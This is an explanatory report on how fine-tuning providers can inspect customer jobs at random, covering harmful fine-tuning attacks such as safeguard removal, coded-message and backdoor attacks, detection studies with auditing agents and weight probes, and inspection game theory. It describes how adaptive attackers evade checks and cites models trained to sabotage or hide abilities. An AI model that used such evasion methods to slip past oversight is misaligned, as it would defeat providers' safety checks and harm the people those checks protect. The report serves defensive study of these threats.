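# Randomized inspection of fine-tuning jobs when attackers adapt to the checks

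## How fine-tuning services work and what providers check

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller, specialized set of examples, so that it does a particular task better or writes in a particular style. Several AI companies, called providers, sell this as a service. A customer uploads a dataset, and the provider trains one of its models on it, then runs the resulting model on its own computers for the customer to use. Each request to train a model on a dataset is called a fine-tuning job.

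Most customers want a model for a routine task, such as sorting support tickets, but a few may want one that no longer refuses harmful requests. Providers therefore run a screen, meaning a quick automatic check, on every job. They can also give some jobs a deep audit, in which a person or an AI agent investigates the dataset and the resulting model, but this takes far more work. A customer with harmful aims can find out what the provider checks and choose a dataset accordingly. Such an adaptive attacker can exploit any fixed rule about which jobs to audit once they know it. One remedy is to pick jobs for audit partly at random. Game theorists have studied this approach for arms inspections and airport patrols, and much of their work applies here.

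### What harmful fine-tuning does

A chat model refuses some requests because its developer trained it to. That training is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns, and fine-tuning changes those numbers (definitions from Microsoft's *AI on Azure 101*, 2026). A small amount of further training can undo the refusals. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for under $0.20, made the model comply with a wide range of harmful requests. These included tasks that did not appear in the ten examples, so the researchers concluded that the training had removed safeguards in general and had not taught the model anything new.

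Their other two results matter more for inspection. Fine-tuning on 10 to 100 examples that contained nothing openly harmful, and that content moderation tools did not flag, also produced a model that answered harmful requests. Fine-tuning on popular, entirely innocent datasets weakened the safeguards too, though by less. So a provider can't assume that a clean-looking dataset will produce a safe model, or that a customer whose model turns out to be unsafe meant harm.

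The ten-example figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, and is not a reliable guide to current ones, but the underlying weakness has lasted. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested attacks and defenses on more recent open models and again found that purely benign samples can compromise safety training. Attack success depended heavily on the model and didn't rise steadily with its size. Some attacks that worked on earlier models were much less effective on the newer ones.

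Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of damage, and one harmful job can cause both. In "safety alignment drift", the model's refusals change broadly, and ordinary test questions have a fair chance of revealing it. With a backdoor, the model behaves normally until an input meets a condition the attacker chose. An evaluator who doesn't know the condition can question the model at length and see nothing wrong.

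A person who wants a model without safeguards can avoid a provider's inspection by downloading an open-weight model and training it privately. Inspection therefore protects most when the hosted model can do things that open-weight models can't.

### One job from upload to use

Suppose a software firm wants a model that answers billing questions in its own format. To use Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building with AI models, the firm needs an Azure subscription. It chooses a base model and a training method, then uploads a file of example conversations. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists upload checks only for file format, text encoding and size, which must be under 512 MB. Both Microsoft and OpenAI also require at least ten examples, but this minimum offers no protection against misuse because ten examples were enough for the attack in the GPT-3.5 experiment.

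At this point, the provider can already see the account and its history, the base model, the training settings and every line of the dataset. It can turn the customer away, withhold its stronger models or reject the file. However, the file may contain only some of the data used to fine-tune the model, because both companies let a customer start from a model that an earlier job produced.

Microsoft then screens the dataset before any training. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, from the GPT-4 and GPT-4o period, lists four categories: violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, and self-harm. If the screen finds harmful content above a set severity level, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure and does not charge for the job. The thresholds are the same for all customers.

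That uniformity may block honest jobs. In a Microsoft support forum post, *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) described a job that failed for violence. Ayala's organization was building a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and needed the flagged examples. Microsoft had already approved the organization to modify the content filters on models in use, but the approval did not extend to the training screen. The job may well have been honest, since a classifier that has to recognize violent text needs such text to learn from, but one can't be sure from a forum post alone.

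OpenAI's guide for customers, *Supervised fine-tuning*, does not describe any screening of datasets. OpenAI may still screen them, since companies have reasons to keep some checks private.

Training takes minutes to hours. It runs on the provider's machines, so the provider can follow the usual measurements and stop the job at any moment, but it learns little about harm from them. The main one, training loss, measures how badly the model predicts the examples, and it falls whether the examples concern invoices or malware. A job also produces more than one model. At the end of each epoch (one full pass through the dataset), the service saves a checkpoint, a working copy of the model at that stage, and both companies keep the last three available to the customer. Microsoft also lets customers pause a job and deploy the current version after safety evaluations. To know what it is releasing,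 a provider has to evaluate every version that a customer can use.

Customers are also gaining more control over the training. In reinforcement fine-tuning, which Microsoft offers for some models, the model learns from the scores that a grader gives its answers, so the dataset alone no longer determines what it learns. In November 2026, Microsoft released a public preview of Programmed Training, in which the customer writes the training loop, the code that decides what the model learns from at each step, and Microsoft runs the processors (Brady, 2026, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*). The more a customer's code determines what the model learns, the less a provider can find out by reading the dataset, and the more it has to rely on tests of the finished model.

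Those tests come after training and before release. OpenAI assesses the model's behaviour in 13 categories. Hate, self-harm, sexual content and sensitive data account for two categories each. The other five are threatening harassment, violence, illicit acts, propaganda, and advice that violates OpenAI's policies. OpenAI sets a pass threshold for each category in advance. If too many examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories fell short. The customer can retrieve the details and, as OpenAI suggests, use them to decide what to retrain. This information helps an honest firm fix a flawed dataset, but it would also be useful to an attacker. OpenAI's guide does not include the thresholds or the number of test examples.

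Microsoft's second check works in much the same way. An automated evaluator simulates a conversation with the tuned model and measures how often the model produces harmful content in the same four categories that the data screen covers. If the result is above an "acceptable rate", Microsoft refuses deployment, names the categories and again charges nothing for the training run. Microsoft's documented list of categories is narrower than OpenAI's and has no counterpart to the category for illicit acts. Microsoft's strength is that it checks both the data and the model. Experiments by Li and colleagues give some reason to value this, because defenses built for one phase of fine-tuning rarely coped with attacks from another. Neither company publishes how many harmful jobs its checks catch, so outside researchers have had to measure that.

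A model that passes receives a name, which the customer's software uses to call it. The weights normally stay with the provider. Microsoft trains with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a small set of parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. This produces a compact add-on called an adapter. Microsoft's *From fine-tuning to shared serving* (2026) introduced a preview, available since October 2026, in which several adapters share the same computing hardware.

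A provider can prevent all of the harm from a fine-tuned model only by blocking it before release, since a later block only stops further harm. How well Microsoft could limit harm after release depends partly on its records. It does not store training data in connection with its safety evaluations and keeps only the verdict, deployable or not deployable. This protects customers' privacy but makes it harder for an auditor to find out later why a model passed.

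Once the billing model is in use, every question and answer passes through the provider's machines. OpenAI's Responses API, one of the interfaces customers use to call tuned models, stores answers for 30 days by default. The provider can filter outputs, suspend a model or close an account. Microsoft applies content filters to deployed models but lets some approved organizations change them, as Ayala's case shows. Beyond these filters, neither company's fine-tuning guides describe any monitoring designed specifically for tuned models.

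### Who still offers the service

OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, it closed the service on 7 May 2026 to organizations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI gave no reason in the notice. Existing tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, which it has scheduled for 23 October 2026 for several older families, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model that wrongly passed the checks in 2025 can therefore remain a safety problem well into 2027, after new jobs have ended, if its base model is still in service.

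Microsoft has moved the other way. In May 2026, the models it offered for fine-tuning included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions, the reasoning model o4-mini, and four open-weight models in public preview. GPT-5 was available only in a private preview. For existing customers, Microsoft has promised to keep GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 open to new training until at least April 2027, and it will run the tuned versions until October 2027. The number of customers involved may be fairly small. When Microsoft first extended the service, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) mentioned "hundreds of customers" for those two models. A provider with hundreds of customers, rather than hundreds of thousands, could get to know each of them rather well.

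Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, runs a service named Tinker for researchers and developers. Tinker first admitted users gradually from a waitlist, and BGR's *Tinker Is Thinking Machines Lab's First AI Product* suggested that this vetting could help prevent abuse. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company made Tinker generally available on 12 December 2025 and added Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters, to the models that customers can train. The company also releases its own models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids users to disable or remove the models' safety measures, whether they work through Tinker or download the weights. The policy contains no procedure for vetting customers. The company can enforce it after discovering a breach, but breaches are much harder to discover once somebody has downloaded the weights.

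In January 2024, Stanford HAI listed OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Anthropic among the companies that offered fine-tuning or had announced plans to.

These companies describe little vetting of their customers. OpenAI's remaining customers all have a track record, but only because OpenAI stopped admitting new ones. Microsoft requires an Azure subscription and lets only certain roles deploy a model, but the customer's own organization assigns those roles, so they don't help Microsoft judge whom to trust. Microsoft can choose who joins a private preview, such as the one for GPT-5. That may be the most useful vetting of all, because GPT-5 is the strongest model on the list. Most of the others date from 2024 and early 2025, and an attacker gains less from an unguarded copy of an older model.

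### The inspection problem as a game

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's result depends on the other players' choices as well as their own. A theorist describes a game by listing the players, the choices open to each, and the payoffs, which are numbers representing how much each player values each outcome.

A provider doesn't know whether a customer is honest. An honest customer submits the dataset its business needs, whatever the checks. An attacker decides whether to submit a dataset and, if so, from which attack family, meaning a group of harmful datasets that a given check detects at about the same rate. The provider chooses its screens, the depth of its audits, and the inspection probability *p*, the chance that a given job receives a deep audit. It loses when a harmful model goes into use, when it pays for an audit, and when it blocks an honest customer.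 The attacker gains from a working harmful model and loses the price of the job, the effort, and whatever follows detection, such as a closed account. Under the documented checks, the consequences of detection can be very small. Microsoft, for example, waives the charge for a job that fails and invites the customer to fix the data and try again.

A tram line without ticket gates has the same structure. In an invented example, a ticket costs €3 and a rider caught without one pays a €60 fine. Each check costs the tram company €2 in staff time. The company keeps €20 of each fine and the city takes the rest.

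| | Company checks | Company does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Rider buys a ticket | rider −3, company +1 | rider −3, company +3 |
| Rider travels without one | rider −60, company +18 | rider 0, company 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the company always checks, the rider always pays, and each €2 check is wasted. If the company stops checking, the rider stops paying, and checks become worthwhile again. The solution is a mixed strategy, which picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities.

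If the company checks with probability *p*, travelling without a ticket costs the rider an average of €60*p*, which equals the €3 fare when *p* is 5%. If the rider dodges the fare with probability *q*, a check brings the company an average of €20*q* in fines and costs €2, so the company breaks even on it when *q* is 10%. At these two probabilities, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, which makes the pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. The company then earns an average of €2.70 per rider, because nine riders in ten pay €3 and the fines cover the cost of the checks. Each side's probability depends only on the other side's payoffs, so a higher fine leads to fewer checks, and cheaper checks lead to less fare dodging.

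Now suppose the company moves first by publicly binding itself to check slightly more than 5% of riders. Every rider who does the calculation buys a ticket. The company collects €3 from each rider and spends about 10 cents per rider on checks, which leaves €2.90. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium: one player commits to a strategy, and the other responds to it as well as possible. The company checks about as often as before but earns 20 cents more per rider, entirely because of the commitment. The commitment has to be real, because each check loses money when everybody buys a ticket. The company will therefore always be tempted to skip a few checks, and riders who suspect this will start to dodge fares again.

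A fine-tuning provider sets up its checks, runs them on job after job and describes some of them in public, while attackers watch and respond. Unlike tram riders, who can see inspectors, customers can't see how often a provider audits. An inspection rate can't deter attackers who don't know or believe it.

Real checks make mistakes, which the tram example has so far ignored. Their detection rate *d* is the probability that an inspection flags a harmful job, and their false positive rate is the probability that it flags a harmless one. If the inspectors' ticket readers spot only 80% of invalid tickets, a fare dodger's chance of a fine falls from *p* to *p* × *d*, and the company must check 6.25% of riders to deter as well as it did with 5%. Suppose the readers also reject 1% of valid tickets. If inspectors check 1,000 riders, 20 of whom have no ticket, they catch 16 and wrongly accuse about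 10. If only one of the 1,000 has no ticket, they still wrongly accuse about 10 and catch less than one offender on average. Harmful fine-tuning jobs are probably rare too, so a provider that had similar error rates and blocked every flagged job would mostly turn away customers with a problem like Ayala's.

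## How often inspections catch harmful fine-tuning

The least intensive screens check each example in a dataset separately for harmful text. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, showed that a dataset can teach something harmful even when every example in it is harmless. Such screens can also miss text that is openly harmful. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, found that two guardrail models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, blocked much less harmful content when it was embedded in otherwise useful examples. Catching a careful attacker takes a deep audit, in which the provider examines the dataset as a whole and tests the resulting model.

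### An AI agent as auditor

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) measured how well an AI agent can detect harmful fine-tuning. The agent received a customer's dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. A provider would pick a threshold and flag every job that scores at or above it. With a lower threshold, the provider catches more attackers but also flags more honest customers. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, with no special training for the task.

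The researchers prepared eight harmful jobs and five harmless ones, all trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The harmful jobs all got past the existing defenses:

- Two made the model drop its refusals under particular instructions.
- Two taught it to exchange harmful messages in code.
- One mixed 1% of harmful data into an ordinary dataset.
- One used insecure program code, which can make a model misbehave well outside programming.
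- One used insecure code with a backdoor.
- One used number sequences from a misaligned model, which can pass on that model's traits ("subliminal learning").

OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of these datasets. In the one with 1% harmful data, it flagged some examples, but none of the harmful ones.

The harmless jobs were also difficult cases. Two used general collections of instructions and helpful answers, and the others covered proteins and disease, the Kashmiri language, and insecure code written for teaching.

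The agent could use up to six tools. It could view individual training examples, request a summary of the whole dataset, question both the original and fine-tuned models, and run Python code. It could also run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either in its standard form or adapted to an attack it suspected. Adapting the benchmark matters because several of the harmful models looked fairly safe when asked ordinary test questions. In one audit of a job that used a code, the agent worked out the code from three training examples and used it to ask both models a harmful question, which confused the original model but got an answer from the fine-tuned one.

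Egler and colleagues audited every job 20 times with each set of tools, so each set was used in 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 audits of harmless ones. The table gives the detection rate at three false positive rates. The last column, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful audit scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

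| Tools | Detected at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Model queries only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Data viewing only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data viewing and model queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Those two, plus standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Those two, plus adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
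| Those two, plus dataset summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Those two, plus adapted benchmark and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| Full set (all of these and Python) | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

With the full set of tools, the agent detected 56.2% of harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate. The standard benchmark alone detected 19.4%. Of the methods compared, it is the closest to the tests that OpenAI and Microsoft describe running on finished models.

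The most useful single tool let the agent read the dataset. Adding model queries made the results slightly worse, probably because an agent that can question a model freely finds weak spots in honest customers' models too. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong auditor can get harmful answers out of a harmless model. The dataset summary helped with the job whose data was 1% harmful, since an agent that reads only a few examples will usually miss the bad ones.

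At the 1% setting, the full set of tools caught every attack at least some of the time, and subliminal learning was the hardest to catch. The 56.2% is an average over the eight attacks, so it applies to an attacker who picks one at random. An adaptive attacker would pick the attack that the agent catches least often.

### How much the 1% can bear

The 1% false positive rate comes from a single audit. With the full set of tools, the researchers flagged every score of 9 or 10, and one of the 100 audits of harmless fine-tuning jobs scored 9. Raising the threshold to 10 removes that false positive but lowers the detection rate from 56.2% to 6.2%, because 80 of the 90 flagged audits of harmful jobs also scored 9.

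The row above the full set in the table gives another reason for caution. Without Python, the same tools detected only 4.2% at a 1% false positive rate, 52 percentage points less than the full set. Python probably doesn't account for that gap, because the two sets detected almost the same share at a 5% false positive rate and had identical AUROCs. More likely, a few harmless audits happened to score higher in one batch than in the other. The adapted benchmark without the summary looks like a steadier choice, because it detected 45.3% with no false positives and 47.7% at a 1% false positive rate.

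Even if all 100 audits were independent, one false alarm would give only a rough estimate of the true false-alarm rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03% to 5.4%. A batch of 100 would produce at most one false alarm about 4% of the time if the true rate were 5%, and at least one about 10% of the time if it were 0.1%.

The audits were not independent, though, because they covered only five datasets, 20 times each. Other work suggests that false alarms tend to recur on the same jobs. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a method that searches for tasks on which an attacker has poisoned a model's answers. In each of three runs, the method flagged the same one of 30 clean models. Among 48 other clean models, each fine-tuned on a different task, it raised one or two false alarms per run, and one model caused three of the four false alarms in total. That model had learned to use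 the word "record" in almost every answer on its training task, and the method treated this as a sign of poisoning. Repeating the audit 20 times would have produced many false alarms on that model and none on most of the others.

A provider needs to know what share of honest datasets set off the alarm, and five datasets are too few to estimate this well. Even if none of the five reliably set it off, up to 45% of honest datasets still could, at 95% confidence. To show that the share is below 1%, a provider would need about 300 different harmless datasets without a false alarm, which it could fairly easily draw from its many past jobs. The true rate on ordinary jobs could be lower than 1%, since Egler and colleagues chose some of their harmless datasets to be difficult.

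### Costs, pooled audits and better auditors

An audit limited to viewing data and querying the model took about 24 turns and several minutes, and cost about $1. The average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120, so auditing every job this way would add less than 1% to the price. But this audit detected just 20.3% of harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate. Using the full set of tools costs more, because running a benchmark and summarizing a whole dataset both take many more model calls.

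Egler and colleagues also ran ten audits of the same job with data viewing and model queries, then gave the ten conclusions to another agent, which could read the full transcripts and investigate for itself. This method detected 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. Allowing a 1% false positive rate raised detection only to 50.7%.

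Pooling probably works because single audits of the same job vary a lot. One agent may put too much weight on an odd example that the other nine treat as unimportant. Pooling can't correct a mistake that all ten agents make. The test also used the same five harmless datasets as before. Ten audits at about $1 each, plus the final agent's work, cost upwards of $10, or at least 8% of the price of an average job. That seems affordable for jobs a provider has some reason to worry about, and perhaps for all jobs.

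Detection also depends on which model does the auditing. When they could view the data and query the model, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate, and Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model, correctly gave harmless jobs low scores but was poor at drawing out harmful behavior. Current models are much more capable than any of these and would probably catch more, since even working out a code from a few examples was a new ability in 2025. But attackers have access to better models too. The researchers tried and failed to distract their auditing agent with misleading training data, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

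Human help may also improve the results. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, paired a person with an auditing agent to test the checks that Anthropic runs on its own models before release. The pair identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but five models is a very small sample, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, whereas an attacker's model usually behaves well until the attacker uses it.

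### Looking inside the model

A provider holds the weights of every model it trains, so it can look for signs of harmful training without asking the model anything. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, developed a method called TRACE that does this. They first fine-tuned copies of a base model on purely harmful data, on refusals and on ordinary data, and recorded how each kind of training changed the weights. From these they calculated a typical harmful change, *H*, and a typical harmless change, *N*. For a new job, TRACE finds the mixture of the two that comes closest to the actual change in the weights:

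change in weights ≈ *a* × *H* + *b* × *N*, where *a* and *b* cannot be negative

The job's score is *a* / (*a* + *b*). It is close to 1 when the change looks like harmful training and close to 0 when it doesn't.

Bao and colleagues tested TRACE on four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using datasets of 100 examples. When 10% of the examples were harmful, TRACE separated harmful from ordinary jobs perfectly, and at 5% its AUROC was 0.995. At 1%, or one harmful example, the AUROC fell to 0.718. TRACE also gave low scores to models that had learned to refuse the same harmful requests, so a provider could use it to avoid accusing customers whose data contains harmful text for a good reason. That might help a customer like Ayala, whose classifier needed violent examples, though the researchers didn't test classifiers.

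TRACE did badly on backdoored models when its reference set contained none. Its AUROC was 0.232, worse than guessing, because it tended to rate the backdoored models as safer than the clean ones. After the researchers added backdoored models to the reference set, the average AUROC rose to 0.721, ranging from 0.563 on one base model to 0.990 on another. A provider can expect TRACE to work on attack families for which it has already collected examples, but a low score does not prove that a job is safe.

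Results for such methods also vary widely depending on who runs the test. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, compared activations (the signals inside a model as it processes text) before and after fine-tuning, and reported an AUROC of 1.000 when 1% of the training data was harmful. When Bao and colleagues tried CANARY on their own models, they measured 0.548 at 1% and 0.650 at 5%. Parekh's main experiments used a 0.5-billion-parameter model, harmful medical advice as the bad data, and test prompts on the same subject. Bao and colleagues used larger models and other kinds of harm, and they had to adapt the method to their setting. They also retested the weight-comparison method that Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) proposed in *Watch the Weights* for monitoring models without access to their training data. At 1% harmful data, it did no better than guessing. TRACE may also look weaker once other people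 test it.

An AI agent can also interpret these internal changes. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed an agent how a model's activations had changed. The agent identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of models that had learned one narrow thing. Broad training, such as turning a model into a general chat assistant, left little or no trace. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), OpenAI's Astra examined the weights of a small language model. Astra flagged a version poisoned during its original training in all 10 runs, but a version poisoned by later fine-tuning in only 7. Fine-tuning is harder to spot this way because it makes small changes across all the weights. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model than Astra, got only 8 of 21 runs right on the fine-tuned version.

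Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained hundreds of models to have known behaviors, such as playing down fire risks, and then trained one small add-on that made those models describe their learned behavior when asked. A provider could attach this add-on to any customer's model built on the same base. The researchers tested it on nine models that had learned to answer harmful requests in code, an attack unlike anything in the add-on's training. With the add-on, the models described their behavior correctly in 57.8% of attempts, and seven of the nine did so at least once.

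That figure is not comparable with the auditing agent's 56.2%, because Shenoy and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of five guesses was right, and they didn't measure how often the add-on would report similar behavior in a harmless model. In a separate test, the add-on reported hidden abilities in 33.0% of answers from models trained to hide their abilities, and in 15.8% of answers from models that were not hiding any. It may be more useful for helping an investigator than for giving a verdict. On *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviors, an agent with the add-on found the behavior 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next best tool.

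### Probes that detect coded messages

The highest accuracy so far comes from a check built for one kind of attack. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) introduced CIFR, a benchmark for attacks in which a customer teaches a model a code and then uses it to exchange harmful messages with the model. Youstra and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to recognize harmful requests to Llama 3.1 70B. The idea is that a model has to decode a request to answer it, so its activations reflect the request's meaning even when the text looks innocent.

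The probe's accuracy averaged 99.4% across the benchmark's seven codes, three of which were new to it, and its lowest score was 96.8%. OpenAI's moderation tool caught almost nothing. A 2024 Claude Sonnet model, told to watch for coded text, caught every harmful message in five of the codes. In the two codes that disguise messages as ordinary writing, it caught 45.8% and 80.7%.

The figures for the probe and the auditing agent aren't directly comparable, because the probe judges single messages to a model already in use, whereas the agent judges a whole job before release. To use the probe before release, a provider would have to write harmful requests in the customer's code, as Egler and colleagues' agent managed to do. When Youstra and colleagues trained the probe only on plain text, it did poorly on codes, but adding a single family of codes to the training data improved it greatly. They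 didn't test it against attackers who knew about it.

Small error rates also add up when a check runs on every message. At an assumed false-positive rate of 0.1%, a probe that checks 10,000 harmless messages a day would raise about ten false alarms.

### What a flag means for an honest customer

If harmful jobs are rare, many of the jobs a provider flags will be harmless. Providers don't publish how many jobs are harmful, so suppose it is 50 in every 10,000. If the provider audits every job with the full set of tools, at a 56.2% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, it catches about 28 harmful jobs and misses 22. It also flags about 100 of the 9,950 harmless jobs, so only about 22% of the 128 flags are correct.

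In general, if a share *h* of jobs is harmful, the detection rate is *d* and the false positive rate is *f*, then the share of flags that are right is

*hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

The next table applies this formula with *d* fixed at 56.2%. The false positive rates of 0.1% and 5% are both consistent with the auditing study's results.

| Harmful jobs per 10,000 (assumed) | Flags that are right if *f* = 0.1% | If *f* = 1% | If *f* = 5% |
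|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 500 | 97% | 75% | 37% |

When harmful jobs are rare, lowering the false positive rate improves the reliability of flags far more than raising the detection rate does. If 50 of 10,000 jobs were harmful, an agent that caught all of them at a 1% false positive rate would still be wrong in two out of three flags. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1%, with no improvement in detection, would make about three in four flags correct.

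In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), Claude Haiku checked a 1% sample of transcripts from a poisoned training run. Even with the best of several refined prompts, only 1 of its 22 flags was correct. Llama Guard 3, a standard safety classifier, flagged 13 of 409 transcripts, and none of them contained the attack.

Checking flags by hand also costs money. Assuming a specialist spends two hours on each flag and costs $100 an hour, reviewing 128 flags costs about $25,600, while running the $1 audit on all 10,000 jobs costs $10,000. A provider that budgets only for the AI agent could therefore badly underestimate its costs.

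False alarms also affect some honest customers more than others. Egler and colleagues found that their agent gave high risk scores to the protein dataset because it mistook the data for false medical information. It also raised concerns about the teaching examples of insecure code and the Kashmiri model. Customers who work in medicine, computer security or less common languages could be wrongly flagged again and again, while a firm that sorts invoices might never be flagged.

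Some of these alarms point to real problems. The Kashmiri model did sometimes answer harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent. Ordinary training can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, so a provider should judge the model separately from the customer. The provider can hold back a model that fails its tests and help the customer fix it. Closing the customer's account needs much stronger evidence of intent. In the example above, a provider that closed every flagged account would shut out about 100 honest customers to remove 28 attackers.

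## Why inspect at random, and when the threat of inspection deters

Audits can stop harmful jobs and deter attackers from submitting them. Even an audit that misses almost half of harmful jobs can deter attackers who expect to face it often enough and have something to lose if caught. Game theorists, who first studied this problem for nuclear treaties, have worked out how often is enough.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) dates the first serious studies to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on inspections. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes three phases. Until about 1968, theorists concentrated on a ban on nuclear tests. In the second phase, they worked on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, whose inspectors check a country's accounts of its nuclear material,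 so the models had to allow for measurement errors. From 1985, theorists turned to treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, and to the perceived failures of the non-proliferation system in Iraq and North Korea.

Melvin Dresher's 1962 model is one of the earliest. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, present it as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. The inspector can work on only some of the coming days, while the smuggler picks a day to act and learns of each inspection as it happens. A fixed timetable would show the smuggler which days are safe, so the inspector does best to decide at random each day whether to inspect, with odds that depend on how many days and inspections remain.

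### Solving the game for a single job

A simpler version, with one decision for each side, is enough to show when audits deter. A customer who wants a harmful model decides whether to submit a harmful job, and the provider decides whether to audit it. The attacker gains *g* if the attack goes undetected and loses *L* if the provider catches it. An audit costs the provider *k* and catches a harmful job with probability *d*. An undetected attack does damage *D*.

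| | Provider audits | Provider does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker submits a harmful job | attacker *g* − *d*(*g* + *L*), provider −*k* − (1 − *d*)*D* | attacker *g*, provider −*D* |
| Attacker stays away | attacker 0, provider −*k* | attacker 0, provider 0 |

The top left entry is the average payoff to an attacker facing an audit, who gains *g* with probability 1 − *d* and loses *L* with probability *d*. This comes to *g* − *d*(*g* + *L*).

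As with the tram riders, each side's equilibrium probability is the one that leaves the other side indifferent. If the provider audits with probability *p*, an attack is worth *g* − *pd*(*g* + *L*) on average. This is zero when

*p*\* = *g* / (*d*(*g* + *L*))

If the attacker submits a harmful job with probability *q*, an audit prevents *qdD* of damage on average and costs *k*. The provider breaks even when

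*q*\* = *k* / (*dD*)

Both results must be below 1 for this equilibrium to exist. If *k* is greater than *dD*, an audit costs more than it saves even when an attack is certain, so the provider never audits and the attacker always attacks. If *L* is less than *g*(1 − *d*)/*d*, an attack pays even when the provider audits every job. Avenhaus derives the same condition for a country that has signed a disarmament treaty. The country complies only if the detection rate is higher than its gain from cheating divided by the sum of that gain and the penalty.

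Suppose, for example, that an audit costs $5, an attacker loses four times as much when caught as they gain from success, and an undetected attack does $10,000 of damage. If *d* is 0.562, the rate the auditing agent reached with its full set of tools, the provider audits 36% of jobs and the attacker attacks about 9 times in 10,000. The provider loses *k*/*d*, or $8.90, per job. This is the average damage on unaudited jobs, and the average loss on audited jobs is the same because the provider is indifferent between auditing and not auditing.

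Inspections have this effect only if they are random. Avenhaus discusses a case from Munich, where the city treasurer complained in 1997 that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. In equilibrium, the fines should cover the cost exactly. The other figures for Munich roughly fitted the theory, and Avenhaus suggests that the shortfall arose because the checks weren't random enough. Habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors before the inspectors reached them. The inspectors also made too little allowance for differences in how often, when and how long people travelled. A provider that audited every third job, or only on weekdays, would have the same problem as soon as somebody noticed the pattern.

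### Why a larger penalty may not reduce attacks

As with the tram fine, a larger penalty changes only how often the provider checks, because the formula for *q*\* does not contain *L*. If the attacker's loss rises from 4*g* to 9*g*, the provider halves its audits, from 36% to 18% of jobs, and the attack rate stays the same. A harsher penalty discourages attackers at first. But when attacks become rarer, audits no longer save enough to cover their cost, so the provider cuts them, and attacking becomes worthwhile again. The provider doesn't save money either, because its average loss, *k*/*d*, doesn't depend on *L*.

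The political scientist George Tsebelis gave the name "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" to the mistake of treating the chance of getting caught as a fixed fact, like the weather, when it depends on another person's decisions.

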